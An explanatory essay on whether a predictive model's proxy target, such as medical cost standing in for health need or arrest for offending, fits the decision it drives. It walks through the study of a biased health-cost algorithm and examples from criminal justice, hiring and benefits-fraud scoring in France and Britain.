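# Checking whether a model's prediction target fits the decision it drives, before deployment

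## What is a proxy target, and what does it mean for it to fit a decision?

A predictive model uses what an organisation knows about a person to estimate something it does not know. Courts, hospitals, banks and employers use such estimates to decide whom to release, treat, lend to or hire. To build such a model, developers need records of past cases that include the outcome they want to predict. Very often the records do not include it, so developers train the model to predict a proxy target, which is another recorded variable that seems close enough to the outcome.

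A clinic has one nurse who can give extra attention to ten patients next year, and it wants to choose the ten who most need help. Its records don't include need, but they do include bills, so an analyst trains a model to predict next year's bills and gives the nurse the ten patients with the highest predictions. The list looks sensible because sick people tend to have high bills. But a patient who is ill and can't get to appointments has few bills, while a patient due for an expensive, routine hip operation may not need the nurse at all. Even if the model predicted every patient's bills exactly, the nurse would still be sent to some of the wrong patients.

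Bills end up as the proxy target because hospitals collect much of their data to support insurance billing, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper on why accurate predictions so often fail to improve decisions. They see the choice of cost as a natural consequence of how institutions generate data, although a machine learning researcher might attribute it to naivety.

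### The chain from construct to result

Several steps lie between what the clinic cares about and what happens to its patients:

construct → ideal target → actual target → score → threshold → action → result

The *construct* is what the decision is about, in this case health need, and usually nobody can observe it directly. The *ideal target* is narrower. It is what a model would have to predict to serve the decision fully, which for the nurse's list is something like "worsening health over the next year that extra attention could prevent". Moving from the construct to the ideal target requires an assumption. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) note in *Measurement and Fairness* that models for programmes of this kind assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which need not hold for someone whose illness no nurse can affect. With other constructs, people disagree about what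 they mean. In an example from *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), an employer who wants "good" sales staff may have personable people in mind but settle for high sales figures because they are easier to monitor.

The *actual target*, also called the label or target variable, is the recorded variable that developers train the model to predict. It is a *proxy target* when it stands in for an ideal target that nobody recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes Y* for the unobserved target and Y for its proxy, and gives pairs from several fields: medical need and cost of care, recidivism and re-arrest, creditworthiness and loan default, job performance and supervisors' reviews. The gap between a target and its proxy may be wider for some people than for others. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) calls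 the resulting unequal treatment *label choice bias*. The best-known case is an algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost and passed over sicker Black patients.

Past decisions can also affect recorded outcomes, which is called *decision dependency*. If the clinic enrolled a patient in a treatment programme last year, the programme may have raised her bills while improving her health, moving Y and Y* in opposite directions. A related problem is *selective labels*, which are outcomes that exist only for people who received a particular decision. For example, a bank learns whether applicants default only if it lends to them.

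The *score* is the model's estimate of the actual target for one person. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, X is what the records hold, and the score estimates R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the outcome among people whose records look like x. Scores can be poor. When outside researchers checked a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they found that it had missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. The *threshold* t is the cut-off: the organisation acts only on people with R(x) > t. Even with a good score, a badly chosen threshold produces too many false alarms or too few alarms overall.

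The *action* is what staff do about a flag, which may be nothing. In one large pilot with jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored the programmes that a tool recommended. The *result* is what then happens to the person. Wisconsin flags school pupils at risk of dropping out, and an observational study suggested weak or null effects on their success. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising protocol raised graduation by 7 percentage points. The result plausibly depends a lot on what an adviser can offer a student who is flagged.

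### Calibration, sensitivity and threshold

Suppose the clinic scores 100 patients for their chance of high bills and checks their bills a year later. During that year, a second nurse assesses all 100 without seeing the bills or scores and notes who needs help. Her notes are a *reference outcome*, a measure of the ideal target collected independently of the actual target.

| Score: predicted chance of high bills | Patients | Had high bills | Needed help |
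|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 15 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 22 | 30 |

*Calibration* means that people with the same score have, on average, the same outcome, whichever group they belong to. Medical statisticians often also require the outcome rate to equal the score. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of models for joint replacement, calls this moderate calibration and ranks it third of four levels, above agreement between average predicted and average observed risk. The clinic's model is moderately calibrated for bills, because the rates of 10% (6 of 60), 30% (9 of 30) and 70% (7 of 10) match its scores.

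*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, and it changes with the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the clinic flags 10 patients and catches 7 of the 22 with high bills, a sensitivity of 32%. With the same scores and a threshold of 20%, it flags 40 and catches 16, a sensitivity of 73%, but with 24 false alarms. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* makes this point against critics who reject a model for its sensitivity at one arbitrary threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues say sensitivity matters most in emergency triage, where a quick first look at a patient takes little effort but missing a critical condition can do serious harm. They put calibration first in a care programme with few places, because a place given to the wrong patient is unavailable to the right one.

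The last column measures need rather than bills. At the 20% threshold, the clinic catches 15 of the 30 patients who needed help, a sensitivity of 50%. The other 15 are all in the lowest band, where the score is 10% but 25% of patients needed help. Nobody would know this without the second nurse. Passi and Barocas go so far as to say that if training and test data carry the same wrong labels, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". *Disaggregated evaluation*, which measures performance separately for each group of people, has the same problem if it still measures performance against bills.

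### Would a perfect prediction do the job?

We can judge the choice of target separately from the quality of the forecast by imagining that the model predicts its target perfectly, then asking whether acting on that prediction would produce the result the decision is meant to achieve. If it would not, more data and better algorithms will not fix the problem.

As explained above, even a perfect forecast of bills would not fit the nurse's list. But it is exactly what the clinic's finance office needs to decide how much money to set aside for next year. The model and the variable are the same in both cases, so fit depends on the decision as well as the target, and nobody can judge it from the model alone.

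Whether a target fits can depend on the decision, as predictions of missed appointments show. *Preventing patient absenteeism* describes a model that predicts which patients will not turn up, so that a clinic can offer their slots to others. In a prospective test with 1,197 patients, booking by these predictions left an average of 0.51 appointments a day unused, against 6.18 under the usual one patient per slot. The target fits the decision of how to fill a schedule, because a missed appointment leaves a slot empty whatever the reason. But the predictors of absence included a heavier burden of disease and current diagnoses of mood and substance use disorders. A clinic that used the same scores to decide who deserves a scarce appointment would turn away some of its sicker patients. Obermeyer and colleagues make the related point that the intended target can differ from the recorded one. Here,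 a scheduler may have voluntary absence in mind, while the records include every absence, even those of patients who had no way to get there.

Liu and colleagues describe how US judges use the same predictions of failure to appear in court for two decisions: whether to detain a defendant before trial, and whether to order supervised release, which can mean anything from electronic monitoring to help from a counsellor. Detention prevents absconding almost by definition, so a perfect prediction would identify the people whom detention would stop from absconding, though whether the loss of liberty is justified is a separate question. Supervision works only if it changes what the person does, so even a perfect prediction of who would miss a hearing without it doesn't show who would attend because of it.

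Hardly any recorded variable passes the test in full, so fit is best treated as a matter of degree. A clinic with nothing better than bills should compare them with the other variables it holds and with how it would pick patients without a model. The test is too lenient in one respect, because it doesn't account for prediction errors. Some patients with a high no-show score do turn up, and find that the clinic has double-booked their slot.

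### Proxy targets and proxy inputs

"Proxy" also commonly means a model input that carries information about another attribute, which is easy to confuse with a proxy target. In "zip code is a proxy for race in lending", a sentence Tschantz (2022) analyses in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, zip code is the input and race is the attribute. The model might predict loan default, but the sentence isn't about whether default is the right thing to predict. Tschantz's running example is a parole board that wants to know who will reoffend but only has data on who was convicted again. He grants that one could call this substitution "proxying", but says it is not the kind that concerns him and assumes for the rest of the paper that everyone accepts it.

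The remedies also differ, because removing an input such as postal code does not fix a bad target. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the health-cost algorithm did not use race as an input, yet it accurately predicted the difference in costs between Black and white patients. They also argue that if a model does predict its ideal target, race and postal code may be welcome inputs because they can improve its predictions. Whether the law allows their use is a separate question. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists the choice of target and inputs as separate decisions, and approving every input does not show that the target is suitable.

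### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists faced this problem first. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the intended construct, and they held that researchers must investigate it whenever no available criterion is entirely adequate. Checking a test against an expert's rating may not help, since the rating can be as questionable as the test. In their example, a psychiatrist judges a patient "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. They also thought a stand-in could prove better than the measure it was first checked against. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted it over touch.

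The phrase comes from a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". In one of his examples, universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) adapted the phrase for models in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. Kerr wrote about people who respond to rewards. Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people aim at it, also concerns such responses. The problem with a model's target can arise without them, as in the clinic's list, which goes wrong even if no patient has heard of the model.

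AI alignment researchers study a more general form of this gap, in which a system optimises a different objective from the one its designers wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues compare algorithms to a genie who takes wishes too literally.

Jacobs and Wallach applied the psychologists' tools to computer science. They split construct validity into seven aspects and insist that it is always a matter of degree. One aspect, *discriminant validity*, bears directly on the clinic. It requires that a measure not capture things it isn't meant to. The cost of a patient's care depends on her access to care as well as her health, so a model of costs partly measures access. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, conclude that validity comes before fairness. If re-arrest is a poor measure of reoffending,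 it is hard to say what a fairness check on predicted re-arrests shows.

In practice, targets can come about less methodically. Passi and Barocas spent six months doing fieldwork at a technology company, where they followed a project at a subsidiary that sells car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who want a loan. The company wanted better leads. Its staff decided that a good lead was one a dealer could finance, but few dealers shared their financing decisions. So the team used credit scores instead, which it had for about a tenth of its leads. Then, based on market analysis and word of mouth, it changed the target to whether a score was above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The models did little better than chance near the cut-off, and the company halted the project. Afterwards, a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling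 one kind of bad credit from another, without returning to the question of what makes a lead good.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found similar improvisation when they interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage*. The interviewees cared whether a target captured the concept, but they would compromise on this to keep a model simple or cheap. Several set fixed minimums for predictive performance. One decided whether a project went ahead using a cut-off of 0.7 on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing. With only fifteen interviewees, drawn from the researchers' own professional networks, the study can't show how common this is. It plausibly attributes the pattern to accuracy being a single number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence and an argument. Software offers little help, since the researchers knew of only two systems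 built to support the choice of a target, and most other toolkits are used after that choice has been made.

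## What did the study of the health-cost algorithm find?

Many American hospitals and insurers choose patients for a limited number of places, as the nurse does with her ten, but on a larger scale. Their "high-risk care management" programmes give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and the attention of dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the organisations use commercial software to find the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

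The research team had the algorithm's input data, its scores, the variable its developers had chosen to predict, and records of the patients' later health, so it could trace the source of the bias as well as measure it. Researchers who study bias in commercial software usually lack this access because companies keep the software's workings secret.

### The programme and the data

The team studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. It compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white and no other race or ethnicity.

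Each year the software scored patients using their insurance claims from the year before, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital alerted their doctors, who saw some background information and considered whether the programme would help.

The stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. The actual target was each patient's total medical cost over the coming year.

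To check the scores against need, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the hospital's health records. They also looked at blood pressure and at laboratory results that show how severe common diseases are. Their test was calibration, here between Black patients (B) and white patients (W). With R for the score and E for the average of an outcome Y, it requires:

E[Y | R, B] = E[Y | R, W]

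They ran it once with cost as Y and once with health.

### Equal costs, unequal health

| Among patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm passes on cost but fails on health. Black patients cost slightly more than white patients with the same score, but the difference is within about 4%. At the score that brings automatic entry, however, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

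At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure than White patients, by 5.7 points on the upper reading, and worse blood sugar control. The researchers calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

The explanation is that hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Some of that gap reflects which conditions they had, but $1,144 remained after the researchers controlled for the specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

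A good forecast of cost must therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient, so a Black patient has to be sicker to reach the same score. In the paper's words, accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when they are compared with equally ill white patients, so a simple comparison of averages would not have revealed it.

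The hospital's data can't show why less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance isn't the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on transport, childcare and time off work, on how doctors treat Black patients, and on how much those patients trust their doctors. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

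### What the 46.5% means

Of the patients whom the commercial algorithm placed above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. The team then simulated a list with no gap in health between Black and white patients at the cut-off. They compared a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off to 46.5%.

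This figure shows how large the gap at the cut-off was, but it is not an estimate of what a better algorithm would achieve. The swaps relied on conditions recorded during the year, which a model would have to forecast at the start of the year. They also brought in only Black patients, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off stayed there. The models the team later trained give a more realistic idea of what a different target can do.

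### Three models with different targets

The team trained three new models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The models used the same method, left out race, and differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

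| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

(The 14.1% is not the same as the 17.7% above because this cost model is the researchers' own, trained on one hospital's patients.)

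Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the three models perform about equally well on every outcome while the Black share nearly doubles. This understates the benefit of changing the target. A higher Black share would not by itself show that a list is better, but the model trained on conditions also captures 14.8% of all active conditions, compared with 10.5% for the cost model. With the same number of places, the programme would reach about two-fifths more illness. It would lose some ability to find expensive patients, which is a real loss to a buyer who wants to find them.

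### Did the doctors correct it?

For most patients the score was only a prompt, and a doctor could in principle have noticed which patients were sicker than their scores indicated. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black.

The researchers compared the actual share of Black patients with the share expected if the hospital had filled the places at random from patients with the same scores. The expected share was 18.3%, and chance could easily produce a difference that small (P = 0.83). If the hospital had instead picked the patients with the most predicted conditions within each band of scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

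The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but its numbers are also compatible with no correction. The enrolled patients were no sicker than a random draw. They accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% for random selection and 6.4% for selection by predicted health within the same bands. Doctors were not solely responsible for this, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as those about which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home.

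### The manufacturer's response

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, changing nothing else. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test used existing data, and the paper describes releasing the improved version only as a goal.

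The paper doesn't name the algorithm, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells to hospitals. New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth, in a letter to its chief executive, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth publicly defended the product, saying the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

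That is true and undisputed. In a report by Massive Science, an Optum spokesman added that the tool was not meant to help doctors make decisions about care. Obermeyer agreed that it predicted cost equally well for both groups, but replied that "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk", and he blamed researchers and hospitals as well as the developers. PBS reported that Optum also said it advised customers never to treat such tools as a substitute for a doctor's knowledge of the patient. The hospital's enrolment figures give reason to doubt that this advice protects patients.

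### Objections to the study

Hospitals partly hoped that the programme would save money, and the paper calls the manufacturer's choice to predict total cost reasonable. But it cites evidence that such programmes don't reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home. Even a buyer who cares only about money therefore has reason to prefer avoidable cost as the target, and that change alone raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. The use of chronic conditions as the yardstick is also open to question, because a count of illnesses doesn't show who would benefit from the programme.

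Another weakness of counting chronic conditions is that the count depends on access to care, as cost does, because a condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* and add that even blood pressure is missing for people who never come in for care. They therefore use several measures, all of which they consider far less biased than cost. The *Playbook* reports that Black patients were sicker on most laboratory values and at most levels of the score, which is slightly weaker than the 2019 paper's statement that the gap held at any level.

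The error in diagnoses probably makes the study's finding too small, because illness is most likely to go unrecorded among people with poor access to care. The effect is harder to predict for laboratory results. If doctors order blood tests mainly for patients who already look unwell, and are more selective with one group than the other, the patients with results won't be typical of their group.

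The programme could also have distorted the data, since enrolled patients see more nurses and doctors, which raises their costs. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) tested this on artificial records that the 2019 team had released to protect patients' privacy and that had similar statistics to the real ones. The re-analysis split patients into high and low at the 55th percentile, once by number of chronic conditions and once by cost. Among patients with many conditions, 38% counted as low-cost, compared with only 13% of those enrolled in the programme. Among patients with few conditions, 37% counted as high-cost, compared with 64% of those enrolled.

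These differences can't all be attributed to the programme, because the hospital did not choose patients at random. They are also unlikely to overturn the main result, because only 452 of the 48,784 records belonged to enrolled patients, and the 2019 team had found no sign that the programme affected Black and white patients differently. The more striking finding may be that using cost misplaced 38% of the sicker patients, counting Black and white patients together.

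### Does it hold elsewhere?

The detailed results come from one hospital. The best evidence that they hold elsewhere is the manufacturer's replication, although it covered only commercially insured patients, whereas 29% of the hospital's sample had Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The *Playbook* says its authors have since repeated the study in other settings with other partners, but gives no figures. In 2020 the health news site STAT investigated the same practice and found the problem in several algorithms at hospitals across the country, according to a summary by the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020).

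Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found a similar pattern without any commercial software. They trained a simple model on a survey that represents the US population outside institutions, to predict who would be in the top tenth of spending the next year. The model selected 6.8% of Black people and 10.7% of white people. The Black people it selected had slightly more chronic conditions than the white people it selected (5.2 against 4.9) and spent about twice as many nights in hospital the following year (2.6 against 1.3).

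Across the survey's whole population, Black respondents had fewer of the listed conditions than white respondents, an average of 1.8 compared with 2.0, yet rated their own health as worse. Missed diagnoses could explain this, which would support the concern about using conditions to measure health, but so could a difference in age.

Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy also tried keeping cost as the target and giving some training records more weight than others to offset the racial imbalance. The model then selected 11% of Black people and 9.9% of white people, and its accuracy fell from about 73% to 71%. The gap in nights spent in hospital narrowed but didn't close. They say predicting health directly would be better, and offer the method for organisations that insist on predicting cost.

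Giving a cost model less information can also limit the damage. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used the released records to train two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other had 128, all about current health. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

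If two patients are equally sick, the one with bigger bills last year will probably have bigger bills next year. Including past bills therefore improves a forecast of cost but makes the list reflect patients' needs less accurately. Even without past bills, the model still predicts cost rather than health, so leaving them out is a second-best remedy for developers who have no better target.

A newer method called AEquity compares possible targets by how readily a model can learn from each group's data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a significant difference between Black and white patients in the high-risk group when the target was total cost (0.47 on the method's own scale, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The difference was no longer statistically significant when the target was chronic conditions, though significant differences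 remained among lower-risk patients.

Much less is known about whether hospitals and insurers have changed the algorithms they use. In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today", and that many developers still present predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He said the same problem affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. His account carries weight because he has worked with regulators and health systems on these tools, but he doesn't name the products or say how many there are, so the testimony doesn't show whether Impact Pro still ranks patients by cost.

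## How can a recorded outcome misrepresent what the decision is about?

The health-cost algorithm predicted patients' bills well, but it predicted their need for care poorly because bills are an imperfect measure of need. The measurement error was worse for Black patients than for white patients. Arrests, diagnoses and past hiring decisions can fail as targets in the same way. Guerdan and colleagues list measurement error as one of five sources of bias in a target. Another is the effect of past decisions on later outcomes.

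### The construct plus error

With Y* for the unobserved target and Y for the recorded proxy, as before, the proxy is

Y = Y* + e

where e is whatever makes the record differ from the truth. A model trained on Y estimates the average of Y among people with the same inputs X, which is

E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[e | X]

The damage depends on the last term. If every hospital adds a $500 fee to every bill, all predictions rise by $500 and the order of patients stays the same, so the clinic only has to move its cut-off. Random errors do little more harm. Some patients go to an expensive hospital and others to a cheap one, but if their choice of hospital is unrelated to the model's inputs, the differences average out. The model needs more records to find the pattern, and with few records its ranking will be less accurate, but it won't systematically rank any type of patient too high or too low.

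Errors that differ by group don't cancel out. If bills understate one group's need, and the inputs contain any information about who belongs to it, the model learns to underestimate the group's need. Training on more of the same data makes it reproduce the error more precisely.

Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year in group A and $1,500 in group B, where people find it harder to get appointments. A programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, and its model predicts each person's cost exactly.

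| Chronic conditions | Yearly cost in group A | Yearly cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 7 | $14,000 | $10,500 |
| 8 | $16,000 | $12,000 |

A person in A qualifies with six conditions, but a person in B needs eight. Someone in B with seven conditions is therefore turned away while someone in A with six gets in, even though the model predicts cost correctly. The shortfall is $500 per condition, so it is $1,000 for a person in B with two conditions and $4,000 for one with eight. This makes the record least accurate for the sickest people in B, whom the programme is most meant to find.

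If each condition instead cost $1,750 on average in both groups, and each bill could be up to $2,000 higher or lower by chance, some people with six conditions would still get in ahead of others with seven. But this would happen equally often in both groups.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports an experiment on how much one-sided label error lowers a model's overall accuracy. The researchers changed increasing shares of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on positive and negative cases, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in Florida, a simple model scored 0.67 with the original labels, 0.68 with a fifth of the group's positives changed, 0.58 with four-fifths changed, and 0.55 with all of them changed. On a dataset about income, the same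 type of model fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 when all the group's positives were changed. A moderate one-sided error can therefore leave an overall score almost unchanged. The COMPAS labels record re-arrest, a proxy that already contained some error before the experiment added more.

### Unequal access

Diagnosis codes depend on access to a doctor, as the chronic conditions in the health-cost study did. Say that a clinic wants to offer preventive treatment to people likely to develop kidney disease, and trains a model on diagnoses. For yes-or-no outcomes like this, it is easier to write the error as a detection rate. If s is the share of true cases in a group that doctors diagnose, and they never diagnose a healthy person by mistake, then

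recorded risk = s × true risk

Suppose doctors diagnose 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, and one patient from each group has a true risk of 20%. A perfect model of diagnoses scores the patient in A at 18% and the patient in B at 12%, so a cut-off of 15% selects only the first. A patient in B needs a true risk of 25% to reach the cut-off, compared with about 17% in A. The clinic then offers prevention mostly to people who already have good access to care.

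Bills inherit this error from diagnoses and add another, because they also depend on how much treatment follows. Diagnoses can also overstate illness. Frequent testing finds conditions that would never have troubled the patient, which makes people with good access to care look sicker than they are.

### Unequal scrutiny

Judges in the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial. The judges want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but the tools predict whether the person will be arrested for one. An offence leads to an arrest only if someone reports it or an officer sees it, and the police then find the offender. Here too, the share of offences that lead to an arrest can differ between groups.

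Researchers often check risk tools against arrests for violent crime because they believe these arrests reflect behaviour more accurately than other arrests do. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that belief with police records of violent offences in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of the offences by white offenders and 42% of those by Black offenders. For robbery, the rates were 36% and 19%.

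If these rates applied to every offence, and a white person and a Black person were equally likely to commit one, the Black person's chance of being arrested for it would be a quarter lower (a ratio of 42 to 56). A tool trained on such arrests would understate the Black person's risk relative to the white person's, which may surprise readers who expect arrest records to exaggerate Black offending.

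These figures are inconclusive even for violent crime, because they cover only offences that the police knew about and for which someone could describe the offender. Fogliato and colleagues also found that the size and direction of the racial gap depended on the characteristics of the crime, and that arrest rates varied widely between places. Two people who behave identically in different cities can therefore have different chances of arrest, whatever their race.

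For offences that police find by looking for them, the evidence points the other way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. The Seattle researchers used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs.

Speeding allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can measure the behaviour itself. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used the phone locations of 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a speeding citation and paid 23% to 34% more in fines. The researchers found no evidence that differences in accidents or repeat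 offending explained this. An insurer that used citations to measure speeding would overstate how fast minority drivers drive.

A reviewer can't assume that arrest data err in one direction overall. The direction depends on the offence, who reports it and where officers spend their time. The effect on actual risk tools is even less certain. Neil and Zanger-Tishler's (2024) review, *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, found that most tests for racial bias treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, and that little research has tried to measure how much bias arrest records introduce.

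### Biased human judgement

Employers and universities can't observe how well a rejected applicant would have done, and they often disagree about what doing well means. Past decisions are easier to obtain, but *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives two examples of what can go wrong with using them. A recruiting algorithm at Amazon penalised applications from women's colleges. St George's, a medical school in London, trained an algorithm on its earlier admissions decisions. The algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities, and the school withdrew it.

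Selectors might admit men with an assessment score of at least 60 but require at least 70 from women. This double standard changes the outcome only for women who score in the sixties, whom the records wrongly show as unsuitable. A model that matches every one of the selectors' decisions will reject all of these women, so high accuracy here is a sign that the model has learned the double standard. It can do this without being given an applicant's sex if the application names a women's college.

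Here the label comes from the same kind of decision the model is supposed to improve, unlike bills or arrests, so testing the model on more past decisions can't expose the problem.

### One record for two things

Fraud requires intent. A benefits agency can see in its files that a payment was wrong, but rarely whether the person meant to deceive. A target built on wrong payments therefore groups people who lied with people who misunderstood a form.

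France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, has scored claimants since 2010 and now scores more than 13 million households. When a file scores high, investigators may visit the home unannounced, question neighbours and go through bank records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, a joint investigation with Le Monde, the agency's training manual defines the target as overpayments of at least €600 a month for at least six months. In the manual, the agency justified this choice partly by saying that the target "covers 98% of fraudulent payments".

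The manual's 98% is the target's sensitivity, the share of fraud cases it covers, but an investigator needs to know the share of large overpayments that are fraudulent. Suppose that 100 households have overpayments of this size, 20 through fraud and 80 through honest mistakes. The target would be wrong about four of every five households it labels, even if it covered nearly all fraud in the country.

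Of the households the model had flagged since 2019, 35% had to repay money, compared with about 15% in random checks in 2016 and 2017. But in 17% of the investigations the model triggered, the agency owed the claimant money. This is consistent with the model finding complicated files, where mistakes in either direction are more likely.

Complicated files are more common in some groups than in others. In the version used from 2014 to 2020, a low income, disability benefits and a recent change in the family all raised a household's score. Lighthouse Reports calculated an average score of 0.33 for a family with a stable income and 0.66 for a person who works and receives disability benefits. Investigations started at roughly 0.6. The journalists didn't have investigation results for each group, so they couldn't tell whether the people with high scores made more mistakes, committed more fraud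 or neither.

The CNAF told the journalists that the model's goal was to classify files by complexity. In January 2026, it said the current version helps investigators find the files most at risk of large overpayments, and a press file from April 2026 adds correcting errors and identifying money owed to claimants to the model's purposes. Overpayment is a much better target for correcting payments than for catching fraud. But when the CNAF tested the new model in 2025, it still measured targeting by the share of checked files with overpayments of at least €600 for six months. A model chosen that way will find money owed to claimants only incidentally.

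Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag suspicious requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit benefit. Coston describes the department's proxy for fraud as any inaccuracy in a claim, deliberate or not. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which covers the National Audit Office's findings, similarly says the model can flag claims that could contain fraud and error. The exact target isn't public. DWP's official record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives it only as "based on historic Advances outcome data" and withholds most details of the training data.

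The department's fairness assessment for 2024–25 has a related problem. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) counts a referral as correct if a caseworker then refuses the payment, and describes such requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent". If caseworkers refuse some requests for other reasons, such as missing evidence, those requests count as fraud too.

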